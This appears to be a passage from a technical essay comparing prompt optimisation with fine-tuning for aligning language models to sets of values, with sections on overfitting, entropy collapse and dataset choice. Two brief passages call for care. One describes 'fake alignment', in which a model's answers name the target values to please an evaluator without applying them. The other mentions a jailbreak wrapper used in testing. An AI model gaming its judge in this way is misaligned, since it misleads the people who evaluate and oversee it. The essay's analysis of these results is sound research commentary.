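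The last part, meant as a baseline, measures the same resemblance in answers the model gives without any instruction. It doesn't depend on $e$, so it adds the same amount to every candidate instruction's score.

### Collecting answers, then rewriting the instruction

The search starts with 50 questions, eight demonstrations and a simple instruction. For Schwartz's values, the instruction only names the values and tells the model to reflect them. The search then alternates between two steps for up to ten rounds.

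One step keeps the instruction fixed and collects good answers. The program puts the current instruction and three random demonstrations in the prompt and samples ten answers to each of the 50 questions. It rates every answer for conformity and redundancy and keeps a pool of the ten best answers to each question from all rounds so far.

The other step keeps the pool fixed and looks for a better instruction. The program shows a model, usually the target model itself, three demonstrations and four earlier instructions labelled from "poor" to "good", and asks for a better instruction that covers all the values. It repeats this 15 times to get 15 candidates. A candidate scores well if it makes the pooled answers likely, and the best-rated answers count most. To estimate how likely a pooled answer is, the program samples ten new answers using the candidate and averages their similarity to the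 pooled one. The highest-scoring instruction among the 15 new candidates and the 15 best earlier ones is used in the next round.

For Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, the search produced a paragraph with a short explanation of each Confucian value and an instruction to find balanced solutions where the values conflict. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, it produced a five-step checklist whose last step is to review how the answer covered each value.

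### Answers that only name the values

The scores for Confucianism show why the relevance rating matters. Under the plain instruction that the search starts from, GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers received average ratings of 4.290 for benevolence, 3.785 for conformity, 2.980 for tradition and 4.005 for security. The mean of these is 3.765. The answers' relevance rating was 4.390, so the conformity score is

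$$3.765 \times \frac{4.390}{5} = 3.306.$$

The same calculation for other prompts gives the following results.

| Prompt for GPT-3.5-Turbo | Mean of the four ratings | Relevance | Conformity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.445 | 4.95 | 3.411 |
| Plain instruction | 3.765 | 4.39 | 3.306 |
| Plain instruction, with reasoning about the values first | 4.068 | 3.73 | 3.034 |
| URIAL, adapted to name the values | 3.781 | 4.79 | 3.622 |
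| PICACO | 3.946 | 4.80 | 3.788 |

The plain instruction raised the ratings for the values but made the answers less relevant, so the final score was lower than with no instruction. Reasoning about the values first produced the table's highest ratings for the values but also its lowest final score.

Many of these less relevant answers mention the values without applying them. In one case, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to complete the sentence "When my interactions are compassionate...". With a persona prompt, it wrote that such interactions uphold benevolence, conformity, tradition and security, and foster a harmonious environment. With PICACO, it wrote about approaching others with kindness and building connections based on respect. On ratings that go up to 10, the answer that listed the values got 10, 8, 7 and 9, while PICACO's got 10, 6, 3 and 6.

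Jiang and colleagues call this fake alignment and consider it overfitting, either to the named values or to the evaluator. Their relevance deduction is a sensible response, but PICACO's first place in the table depends on it. PICACO's answers sometimes name values too. When asked to combine self-direction with conformity in a sentence about perseverance, the model wrote of "a sense of conformity to the principles of diligence and persistence".

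### How much the search adds

URIAL's handwritten prompt achieved about two-thirds of PICACO's gain over the plain instruction, so most of the improvement required no search. OPRO, an earlier search method that shows a model previous instructions with their scores and asks for a better one, reached 3.713.

PICACO's lead also depends on the model. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, URIAL did slightly better than PICACO on both sets of Schwartz's values. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the plain instruction scored 3.842 for Confucianism and PICACO scored 3.785. The plain instruction also worked much better on o4-mini than on GPT-3.5-Turbo or Llama, though PICACO still brought the largest gain on o4-mini. A newer model may need less help to understand how to act on a list of values.

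Jiang and colleagues also ran the search without the baseline term. Because that term adds the same amount to every candidate, removing it shouldn't change which instruction scores highest. Yet the Confucianism score fell from 3.788 to 3.691, while the liberal score hardly changed. This suggests that two runs of the search can differ by about 0.1 through chance alone, which is more than PICACO's lead over OPRO. That lead was statistically significant across the 800 test questions, but the significance test compares one finished instruction with another, so it doesn't account for variation between searches.

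### Fine-tuning the same model

For the training comparison, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's service. Their Confucian examples came from FULCRA, a dataset labelled with Schwartz's values. They took every example that showed at least three of the four values, about 1,500. They left out the liberal set because fewer than 50 examples qualified. For the helpful and harmless sets, they took 2,000 examples from HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations with AI models in which people marked the better of two responses.

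They trained three versions. The first used the original data. The second used data that GPT-5.4, a far newer model, had rephrased and expanded to five times the size. The third was trained with URIAL's instructions instead of the plain instruction. They also tested GPT-4o-mini without extra training, as a stronger substitute for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

| Model and method | Confucianism | All eight helpful and harmless values | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
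|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, plain instruction | 3.306 | 4.082 | 4.247 | 4.032 |
| The same after SFT | 3.258 | 4.121 | 4.210 | 4.081 |
| The same after SFT on fivefold data | 3.777 | 3.314 | 3.250 | 3.266 |
| SFT with URIAL's instructions | 2.805 | 2.491 | 2.443 | 2.494 |
| GPT-4o-mini, plain instruction | 3.764 | 4.193 | 4.241 | 4.083 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo with PICACO | 3.788 | 4.257 | 4.287 | 4.173 |

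PICACO scores highest in every column. Jiang and colleagues conclude that it is better than simple SFT for aligning a model with several values. They stress that the model did worse after SFT than before it when given the same instruction, possibly because it overfitted to the limited samples.

The table only half supports that last point, and it would be fairer to say that plain SFT hardly changed the scores. It lowered them on two sets of values, Confucianism and helpfulness, and raised them on the other two, but all four changes are smaller than 0.05 on a scale from 1 to 5. The four results are also not independent, because the three helpful and harmless sets share values and a source of training data.

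GPT-4o-mini with the plain instruction scored within 0.03 of PICACO on Confucianism. Switching from an old model to a better one may achieve as much as either method.

### Was it overfitting?

Jiang and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but it is a guess, because they report no training or validation curve that would show whether the model overfitted. They also don't give the learning rate or the number of epochs.

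The training data could also be the problem. FULCRA examples needed to show only three of the four Confucian values to be included, so training on some of them may have taught the model to leave one out. The HH-RLHF answers came from 2022 models, and an instruct model like GPT-3.5-Turbo may have had little to learn from them. If so, even perfect learning from these examples would not have raised the scores much.

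The results with fivefold data are harder to explain. On Confucianism, SFT gained 0.519 and came within 0.011 of PICACO, effectively a tie. Some of this gain may come from GPT-5.4's better writing rather than the larger number of examples. On the helpful and harmless sets, the same procedure lowered scores by 0.8 to 1.0 points, leaving the model below the 3.891 it had scored with no instruction. Jiang and colleagues suggest that expanding a dataset amplifies both its strengths and its flaws.

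A shortage of examples alone can't easily explain both results, since adding rephrased copies helped in one case and did great damage in the other. Overfitting is still possible, because the copies add no new situations, and training for the same number of epochs then takes five times as many updates. Scores on the training data and on held-out examples would have helped distinguish these explanations.

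Training with URIAL's instructions produced such poor results that they seem to reflect a failed setup more than a limit of fine-tuning. The instructions introduce a list of conversations, but an ordinary training example contains only one, and this mismatch may have contributed to the problem. Jiang and colleagues conclude only that instructions which work well in a prompt don't transfer directly to training.

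Other work shows that training on Schwartz's values can have a clear effect. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) fine-tuned models toward one value at a time, using only numerical ratings on questions from value surveys. With the same amount of data, SFT shifted the models' probabilities more on average than DPO. It also did better than activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations while it writes. For several values, the effect of training carried over to moral judgements and to decisions in a sequence of situations. Training on conformity, one of the four Confucian values, changed the survey answers but did not carry over.

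The choice of examples matters here too. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) pairs an answer that strongly expresses a value with one that does not, then fine-tunes a model on these pairs using DPO with LoRA. Jiang and colleagues' fine-tuning examples lacked this contrast.

### Different amounts of help

PICACO received much more help in this comparison than SFT did. Its instruction went through up to ten rounds of revision based on GPT-4o-mini's ratings, and GPT-4o then judged the results using similar criteria. Jiang and colleagues report no comparable use of a judge to improve the fine-tuned models.

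PICACO's instruction also came with three demonstrations, while the fine-tuned models with the plain instruction had none, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights. It would have been informative to give the fine-tuned model PICACO's prompt, or to train on the 500 answers in PICACO's pool, which the evaluator had already selected.

Jiang and colleagues address the worry that PICACO was merely optimized to score well with its evaluator. They repeated the search with Moonshot-V1-8k, a somewhat weaker model from another developer, in place of GPT-4o-mini. The Confucianism score was almost the same, at 3.796 compared with 3.788. PICACO also came first among five prompting methods in their human study, scoring 3.674 for Confucianism and 3.186 for the liberal set, compared with 3.585 and 3.145 for the runners-up.

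A second judge, DeepSeek-V3.1, gave more mixed support. It ranked PICACO first of the five on both of Schwartz's sets for GPT-3.5-Turbo. For Gemini 1.5 Flash, it ranked PICACO third on Confucianism and fourth on the liberal set. The method of reasoning about the values first ranked highest on both.

The human ratings in particular are good evidence that PICACO outperforms other prompts on GPT-3.5-Turbo. But neither the human raters nor the second judge scored the fine-tuned models, so their results don't show whether the gap between PICACO and SFT would hold under a different judge.

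### New tasks and a jailbreak

On the 72 out-of-distribution prompts, PICACO again came first among the methods tested on GPT-3.5-Turbo, but by a smaller margin. It scored 3.598 for Confucianism, against 3.491 for the question alone, and 3.323 for the liberal set, against 3.206. These gains are about a quarter as large as those on the main test questions. URIAL, which had done well on the main test, fell to 2.648 for Confucianism and 2.726 for the liberal set, far below the scores for the question alone, which shows that a prompt that works on familiar kinds of questions can lower scores on others.

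Jiang and colleagues also wrapped the questions for the harmlessness set in a jailbreak, a text designed to make a model ignore its safety training. With PICACO, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave less harmful answers that still explained why it could not help. However, the researchers used the same jailbreak text throughout the search for an instruction, so the instruction had already adapted to this attack. The result shows that PICACO can find a defence against a known attack, which is easier than resisting a new one.

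Neither test included a fine-tuned model. PICACO may well generalise better than SFT on a small dataset, but these experiments provide no evidence either way.

### Five hundred concepts instead of four values

A larger comparison comes from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside models. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested ways to make a model include a given concept in its answers. They used the instruct versions of Gemma-2, an open Google model, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Each test used a list of 500 concepts, from biographical information to C++ syntax.

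Each concept had 144 training examples, but fine-tuning used only the 72 that contained the concept. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction from a description of the concept and could add its own examples. Prompting therefore needed none of the 72 training examples, although GPT-4o-mini had written those too.

The model then answered ten ordinary requests per concept. An LLM judge rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the request ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

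$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

or zero if any rating is zero. In one example, the model had to explain natural selection while expressing positive sentiments and enjoyable experiences. Its prompted answer got 1 for the concept and 2 for both relevance and fluency, which gives 1.5. An answer stuffed with cheerful phrases that ignored natural selection would have scored zero.

The table shows each model's results averaged over the two concept lists. LoReFT is similar to LoRA but trains small changes to a model's internal activations instead of its weights.

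| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| SFT of all weights | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |

On the smaller model, prompting and the best form of fine-tuning tied. On the larger one, prompting improved by half, while LoReFT improved only slightly and LoRA got worse. A larger model seems to follow a written instruction better, but it did not learn much more from the same 72 examples. The figure for full-weight SFT is less certain than the others because Wu and colleagues had the resources to test it on only 20 concepts.

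AxBench tuned the settings for each training method separately, on ten concepts, so its fine-tuning settings were chosen more carefully than those in the PICACO comparison. They may still have limited LoRA, which changed only one type of weight matrix in four layers of the model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a score of 0.914 for LoRA at rank 8 on AxBench's 500 concepts with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, using learning rates selected by the judge's score. The original study reported 0.64 for LoRA and 0.71 for prompting. The setups may differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but fine-tuning appears to do much better when its settings are chosen using the judge's score, as PICACO's instructions were.

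The training objective matters too. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used a form of preference training, rather than imitation of example answers, to learn small changes to a model's activations. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, this beat existing steering methods trained by imitation and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting, though prompting was still better at bringing a concept into the answers.

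AxBench is only an indirect guide to values. It prompts the model to include a concept even where it seems out of place, and its judge checks the answer for that concept. A model could therefore score well on tradition by mentioning old customs in a reply about the memorial dinner, without giving them any weight in its advice.

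## Why can fine-tuning on a small dataset overfit?

Jiang and colleagues suspected overfitting when fine-tuning left GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores almost unchanged. Overfitting can mean several different failures, and a check that finds one can miss the others. The table below gives an example of each for a model trained on conversations that show respect for tradition.

| Failure | What it would look like | How to detect it |
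|---|---|---|
| Memorising the examples | The model can recite its training answers, but its advice on new questions is no better | Compare loss and answer quality on training questions and held-out ones |
| Copying a shared style | Every answer has the tone and layout of the examples, but the advice ignores custom | Score the content against a checklist, separately from the tone |
| Learning only the commonest answer | The model recommends attending every family event, whatever the circumstances | Score the cases with the rarer answer separately |
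| Losing variety | Twenty answers to the same question are almost identical | Sample repeatedly and measure how much the answers differ |

Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, is a separate problem.

### Room to memorise

Even a cheap form of fine-tuning trains far more numbers than a small dataset has tokens. For a weight matrix with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, LoRA at rank $r$ trains $r(m+n)$ numbers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with seven such matrices each. The sum $m+n$ is 8,192 for two of them, 5,120 for another two and 18,432 for the remaining three, which makes 81,920 per layer. At rank 16, the total is

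$$16 \times 81{,}920 \times 32 = 41{,}943{,}040,$$

or about 42 million. Now take 1,500 training answers, roughly what Jiang and colleagues had for Confucianism, and suppose that each is 100 tokens long. They supply 150,000 targets, so there are about 280 trainable numbers for every token the model has to predict.

The LoRA matrices have ample room to store the answers word for word. Picking one token out of Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so the dataset contains at most 2.6 million bits. The matrices could hold that much if each number in them stored a sixteenth of a bit.

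But the ratio of trained parameters to targets only shows that memorisation is possible. Full fine-tuning of the same model trains 8 billion parameters, more than 50,000 per target. That is about 190 times as many as LoRA trains, but the overfitting isn't 190 times worse. Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, found that the loss on test questions began to rise somewhat earlier with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, around the third epoch. Test accuracy held up with both methods.

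Pre-training is a large part of why fine-tuning on a small dataset tends to overfit less than training from scratch. Fine-tuning starts from weights that already work and takes a limited number of small steps, so it tends to end up at a nearby solution. *Visualizing and Understanding the Effectiveness of BERT* (2019) tested this on BERT, an early language model with 345 million parameters, using a dataset small enough that training from scratch would normally overfit. Training for twenty epochs beyond the usual five left the error rate on new cases about the same, and the weights stayed close to where they had been, inside a wide region of low error. However, BERT only had to choose a label, which is easier than writing advice.

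Longer pre-training can make a model harder to fine-tune. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B after instruction tuning in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several benchmarks than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. They attribute this to the weights becoming more sensitive to any later change as pre-training continues.

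### When the loss and the answers disagree

The standard test for memorisation is to track the loss on held-out examples and stop training when it starts to rise, but this can be too soon. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, reports that the fine-tuned models' held-out loss got worse after one epoch. Further epochs still improved their answers, as measured by human ratings and by the scores of a reward model, which predicts what people will prefer.

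Ruan and colleagues saw the same thing when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 general questions and answers. They measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely tokens. They also measured how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the usual correction for length.

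| Epochs | Perplexity on test answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 2.90 | 5.9% |
| 2 | 2.95 | 7.6% |
| 3 | 3.23 | 10.3% |
| 6 | 6.67 | 11.6% |
| 8 | 12.65 | 10.1% |
| 10 | 21.88 | 10.8% |

Anyone who had stopped at the lowest perplexity would have ended up with about half the win rate of the later models.

The way SFT changes probabilities explains how this can happen. At each position in a training answer, one step pushes the score of token $j$ in proportion to

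$$\mathbf{1}\{j = y_t\} - p_\theta(j \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where the first term is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for all others. The example's token therefore goes up, and every alternative goes down, including perfectly good ones. Over many epochs, the alternatives become extremely improbable. Suppose a held-out answer about the memorial dinner begins with "Tradition", while the model prefers to begin with "Family". If the probability of "Tradition" falls from 0.2 to 0.001, the loss on that token rises from 1.6 to 6.9. The model starts with "Family" in both cases, and its advice may be just as good. The loss depends on all the probabilities, while a judge sees only the answer that the model actually gives.

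Such a rise in loss still has drawbacks. Ruan and colleagues compared a model after 3 and 10 epochs of a longer run on 100,000 maths solutions. Accuracy on the main test was almost the same, at 75.6% and 76.4%, but the later model was more overconfident. It was also more fragile, averaging 72.4% against the earlier model's 74.1% when the researchers added a harmless sentence such as "Today, we'll work through this problem together and find a clear solution". The extra training also made it easier to work out which examples had been in the training data, which would matter if they were private conversations. The score on a simple test for identifying them rose from 58.5 to 72.2, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

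The strongest case for ignoring held-out loss comes from reasoning tasks. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained base models on long worked solutions for a fixed 51,200 updates. Olmo3-7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher on maths and science tests after 128 epochs on 400 examples than after one epoch on 51,200. Held-out loss rose substantially with repetition, and by 32 epochs the model's top prediction matched every token in a sample of the training answers. Accuracy stopped improving around then.

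Someone with only 400 examples can't choose to train on 51,200, so it is more useful to compare different numbers of epochs on the same examples. With 1,600 solutions written by a larger model, training for 16 epochs instead of 4 raised average accuracy from 22.1% to 35.5%.

However, much of this improvement came from the models learning to finish their answers. After one epoch, they finished their reasoning in only 24% of attempts, compared with 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished attempt can't be right. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. So repetition seems to have taught the models to reason at length and then conclude more than it taught them mathematics. An instruct model that gives advice already finishes its answers, so it may gain much less from 128 epochs.

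*Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) reports a case in which held-out loss was useful for choosing when to stop training. On a set of programming problems, the loss was 0.409 after one epoch, 0.389 after two, 0.444 after three and 0.501 after five. The epoch with the lowest loss was also among the best for the chance that at least one of 100 attempts solves a problem. A model does better on that measure if it can produce many different solutions, an ability that overtraining reduces. Held-out loss therefore seems more informative when variety matters than when users see only one answer.

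### Learning rate, epochs and when to stop

Advice such as "train for three epochs" is hard to apply to a small dataset, because the number of updates in an epoch can vary widely. With 1,500 examples, three epochs take about 36 updates if each update averages over 128 examples, as in Ruan and colleagues' experiments, but 4,500 if each update uses a single example, as in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments.

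The learning rate determines how far each update moves the weights. In Ruan and colleagues' tests with LoRA, a rate of 0.000002 was too low for the model to memorise its training data in ten epochs, while at 0.0002 the model memorised it quickly. A rate of 0.00002 only delayed overfitting. Test perplexity stayed fairly low for ten epochs but reached 16 after twenty, though accuracy was still above 70%. But a small dataset doesn't necessarily need a lower rate. The best rate was 0.0002 with 5,000 examples and 0.00002 with 100,000, probably because fewer examples mean fewer updates per epoch.

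Extra epochs can also damage abilities that the training data doesn't cover. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tracked models on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check. Qwen3-8B scored 0.78 before tuning, 0.73 after two epochs of full fine-tuning on a support task, and 0.34 after eight. LoRA did the same kind of damage. The judged quality of answers on the trained task stopped improving after about two epochs. With only 50 examples, the task scores were noisy and sometimes peaked at four epochs.

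Early stopping means saving copies of the model during training and keeping the best one, but which copy is best depends on the measure. In one of Ruan and colleagues' LoRA runs, the copy with the lowest held-out perplexity came from epoch 2 and scored 51.7% on familiar kinds of maths problems and 70.6% on unfamiliar ones. The copy with the highest held-out accuracy came from epoch 9 and scored 53.0% and 67.9%. Ruan and colleagues recommend training for one to four epochs, or choosing the most accurate copy among those whose perplexity has not risen too far. A developer training a model toward a value could use an LLM judge's ratings in place of accuracy.

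It's hard to spare examples from a small dataset to decide when to stop training, but it may not take many. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, 16 held-out problems led to the same choice of epoch as 49. The best epoch also came later with half as many training problems, so a stopping point found on one dataset doesn't carry over to one of a different size.

### Copying the style of the answers

Held-out loss doesn't reveal overfitting to an author's phrasing when that author wrote all the examples, including the held-out ones. A model that learns only the phrasing will still predict the held-out answers better.

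*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports a clear case of overfitting that did not show up in the usual measure, loss on held-out data. The researchers fine-tuned a model on reference answers to research goals, which another model, Llama-4-Maverick, had summarised. The held-out loss fell from 1.984 to 1.127, and they kept the copy with the lowest loss. But when a separate judge checked each answer against a list of requirements for the research goal, the fine-tuned model met fewer and fewer of them. It had started to imitate Llama-4-Maverick's style and wording while its content got worse.

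Poor examples can't easily explain this, because the reference answers met far more of the requirements than the original model's answers did. The fine-tuned model mostly learned how the reference answers sounded.

If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right, a small dataset is mostly for teaching style. Copying a style is a failure only when the developer wanted something else, such as advice that gives real weight to tradition. The eight conversations about tradition are at particular risk of this failure because GPT-4o drafted all the answers. An answer with exactly the right tone could still fail every item on a checklist for the memorial dinner, such as whether it considers what the dinner means to the family, whether this affects the recommendation, and whether it deals with the concert.

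### Always answering yes

When the training answers are short judgements instead of advice, a model can do well by learning which answer is most common. Suppose that people judged 70 of 100 cases acceptable. A model that answers "acceptable" whatever the case agrees with people 70% of the time, but it is wrong about all 30 unacceptable cases.

By comparison, a model that is right about 48 of the 70 and 21 of the 30 agrees with people only 69% of the time, but it can tell the two kinds of case apart. If we average the success rates for the two kinds, the first model gets 50% and the second gets 69%.

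The loss doesn't actually push a model to say yes every time. If the model can't distinguish the cases, it has to give yes the same probability $p$ in all of them, and its average loss is

$$-0.7 \log p - 0.3 \log (1-p).$$

The loss is lowest at $p = 0.7$, which matches the overall share of people's answers that are yes. But if the developer always takes the model's most probable answer, the model will answer yes in every case as long as $p$ is above 0.5. Sampling would restore the mix of answers but lower the agreement from 70% to $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$. Accuracy is therefore higher for a model that always says yes than for one that says yes and no as often as people do.

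In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) found this failure when they audited how language models judge the division of scarce resources. Their questions made the reader one of four pirates sharing ten pieces of treasure. Some asked whether the pirate's share was acceptable, and others asked whether the pirate would keep it or swap with someone else. The questions also differed in whether they revealed everyone's shares and how much the other pirates valued them.

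The researchers had 1,500 answers from 150 people. They used LoRA to fine-tune Phi-4-14B and Gemma-3-27B for one epoch on 1,190 of the answers, then tested the models on the other 310, which covered different scenarios. The table shows how often the models agreed with individual people. The last column shows the agreement rate from giving each question's most common human answer, which is the highest rate possible for a model with one fixed answer per question.

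| Question and information shown | Phi-4 before | Phi-4 after | Gemma-3 before | Gemma-3 after | Commonest human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable? Own share only | 55.7% | 78.7% | 32.8% | 70.5% | 88.5% |
| Acceptable? All shares | 27.4% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% | 84.9% |
| Acceptable? All shares and others' values | 5.7% | 64.2% | 37.7% | 64.2% | 79.2% |
| Keep or swap? All shares | 80.6% | 88.1% | 70.1% | 16.4% | 88.1% |
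| Keep or swap? All shares and others' values | 60.7% | 53.6% | 58.2% | 17.9% | 66.1% |
| All questions | 46.0% | 72.8% | 55.7% | 49.7% | 81.4% |

Phi-4's 27-point gain in the bottom row overstates how well fine-tuning worked. In the second and third rows, where Phi-4 improved most, it went from mostly answering no to answering yes in every case. Its scores there, 79.5% and 64.2%, are just the proportions of people who said yes. Gemma-3 got the same two scores after fine-tuning, so it probably also answered yes every time.

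On the comparison questions, Gemma-3 lost 54 points in the first version and 40 in the second. Han and colleagues describe these drops as confusion. Phi-4 gained 7 points in the first version and lost 7 in the second.

They conclude that current datasets of human judgements about fair division are too small for real alignment, but say this doesn't settle whether fine-tuning works in general. The size of the dataset is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The 1,190 answers covered only 298 scenarios, and people often disagreed about the same scenario, so the model was trained on contradictory examples. Each answer was also only about a word long, so the dataset was far smaller than the same number of pieces of written advice would be. Training lasted only one epoch, so repeated passes over the data can't have been the cause.

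The way Han and colleagues read the answers may also have contributed. They took the most probable answer from the open models, so a Phi-4 that gave "yes" a probability of 0.95 for generous shares and 0.55 for stingy ones would also have answered "yes" every time. It would be better to compare the model's probability of "yes" in each scenario with the proportion of people who said yes. If the two rise and fall together, the model has learned something about fairness that its one-word answers don't show.

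### Losing variety

A model can also give good answers but always the same ones. Researchers often measure this using the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v) \log p(v),$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69. If one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06. Entropy collapse means that it falls close to zero almost everywhere, so that repeated sampling keeps producing nearly the same text.

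Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tracked entropy while they trained two instruct models on maths solutions for about ten epochs. With ordinary SFT, entropy dropped markedly after each epoch, when the model began to see the same examples again. The same sawtooth pattern appeared when they trained a 4-billion-parameter base model on preferred answers from UltraFeedback, a general dataset of rated responses. Neither dataset was small, but the pattern is still relevant to small ones because a model that trains on 1,500 examples sees them again much sooner.

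Proximal SFT is meant to reduce overfitting by limiting how far training can raise a token's probability at one time. It compares the current model with a recent copy. Once a token is 28% more probable than it was in the copy, the token stops contributing to the update until the program refreshes the copy. A token with a probability of 0.10 in the copy can therefore rise to no more than about 0.128 before the next refresh.

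Proximal SFT kept entropy from collapsing, with maths scores only slightly lower than after ordinary SFT. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 47.0% on six maths tests after proximal SFT and 48.0% after ordinary SFT. The difference was much greater in following instructions, where the model scored 73.9% before training, 73.0% after proximal SFT and 54.4% after ordinary SFT.

On UltraFeedback, the benefit of proximal SFT appeared only after preference tuning. Before that stage, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 12.2% for ordinary SFT and 11.8% for proximal SFT. When Zhu and colleagues added preference tuning, the rates rose to 17.0% and 23.3%, respectively. Preference tuning requires a model that still gives some probability to several different answers, and ordinary SFT had left less variety. Part of the difference may reflect how much each model had learned before preference tuning, since proximal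 SFT was clearly behind on another benchmark, MT-Bench, at that point.

Ruan and colleagues measured the variety of answers with an index of how many different word sequences they contain. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 47.7 after three epochs with LoRA to 37.7 after ten. Mistral-7B's score fell from 54.2 to 37.4 with full fine-tuning.

Some loss of variety is intended, and in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell while accuracy rose. Whether the loss is harmful depends on the model's purpose. A company that wants a consistent tone may welcome it. But a model meant to reflect the values of a population that disagrees, as people did about the pirates' treasure, has failed if it can give only one answer, even a good one.

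### Which datasets help

The experiments so far mostly vary how long a model trains, but Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) studied the training data in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments...*. They fine-tuned 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters on ten datasets, in more than 1,000 runs, and tested them on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and following instructions.

The best predictor of improvement was the base model's perplexity on the training data. Datasets that the base model could already predict fairly well usually helped more. Perplexity mattered more than whether the training data and the test covered similar subjects, and answer length had only a modest effect. Improvement correlated most strongly with changes to the models' middle layers, although the upper layers changed the most.

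Models trained on 20,000 examples had no consistent advantage over those trained on 1,000, so a small dataset is not necessarily a handicap. LIMA's 1,000 carefully chosen examples helped less than 1,000 examples from Alpaca or UltraChat, which are less selective datasets.

One likely reason predictable data works better is that surprising tokens cause larger updates. By the formula given earlier, a training token with probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, while one with probability 0.01 gets a push of 0.99. In a small dataset, a few strangely written answers can therefore have a large share of the influence on the model. *Compatibility-Aware Dynamic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reduces the weight of examples to which the model assigns unusually low probability, applies a related correction to single tokens, and reports better results than ordinary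 SFT on mathematical reasoning.

It is easy to measure the perplexity of a few hundred examples before training, but favouring low-perplexity examples has a drawback when the goal is to teach values. The most predictable answers are the ones the model would have given anyway, so training on them teaches it little. An answer that gives tradition more weight than the model normally would has to be somewhat surprising to the model. Harada and colleagues tested no dataset of values, so we don't know how much surprise is too much. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the unfamiliar judgement and express it in familiar language.

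### Do larger models overfit more?

Larger models can memorise more, and several studies find that they do so sooner. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) found that when pre-training repeats a small pool of text in one language or subject, larger models begin to overfit the pool earlier. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found the same in models that don't write strictly from left to right, and found that more unique data delays overfitting.

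Some fine-tuning experiments also found more overfitting in larger models. Ruan and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. With prolonged training, perplexity on test answers rose most in the larger versions. They link this to large models' greater capacity for memorisation, citing *Memorization Without Overfitting* by Tirumala and colleagues (2022). *ST-MoE* (2022) compared a dense model with a sparse one, which has more parameters but uses only some of them for each token. The sparse model overfitted on a task with 250 training examples but beat the dense model by several percentage points on a task with 138,000.

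Larger models can overfit sooner and still perform better. In the pre-training study, they reached a lower loss at their best point, and in Ruan and colleagues' tests they were generally more accurate.

Kopiczko and colleagues' results suggest that a smaller model can overfit more than a larger one. Qwen3-4B memorised its training data faster than Qwen3-8B. The smaller model's accuracy peaked at 29.1% after 8 epochs and fell to 12.4% after 128, while the larger model's peaked at 37.6% after 16 and fell only to 30.4%. But they chose each model's learning rate separately, so a higher rate for the smaller model could also explain the difference.

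On balance, the evidence supports training a larger model more gently rather than choosing a smaller one to avoid overfitting. Ruan and colleagues found that larger models do best with lower learning rates. Larger models can also pass their best point after fewer epochs, so it makes sense to save copies more often. The largest models in these two fine-tuning comparisons had 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the pattern could differ in the much larger ones that companies now offer for fine-tuning.

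## What carries over to new situations from a prompt and from training?

Overfitting concerns new cases of the same kind as the examples. When users ask about other kinds of cases, a model can carry over too little from the examples or too much. Given eight conversations about family customs, it may respect tradition when someone asks about a memorial dinner, but not when a town council asks whether to move a 200-year-old market. Or it may apply that respect too broadly and recommend folk remedies over medicine.

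### Facts that work in only one direction

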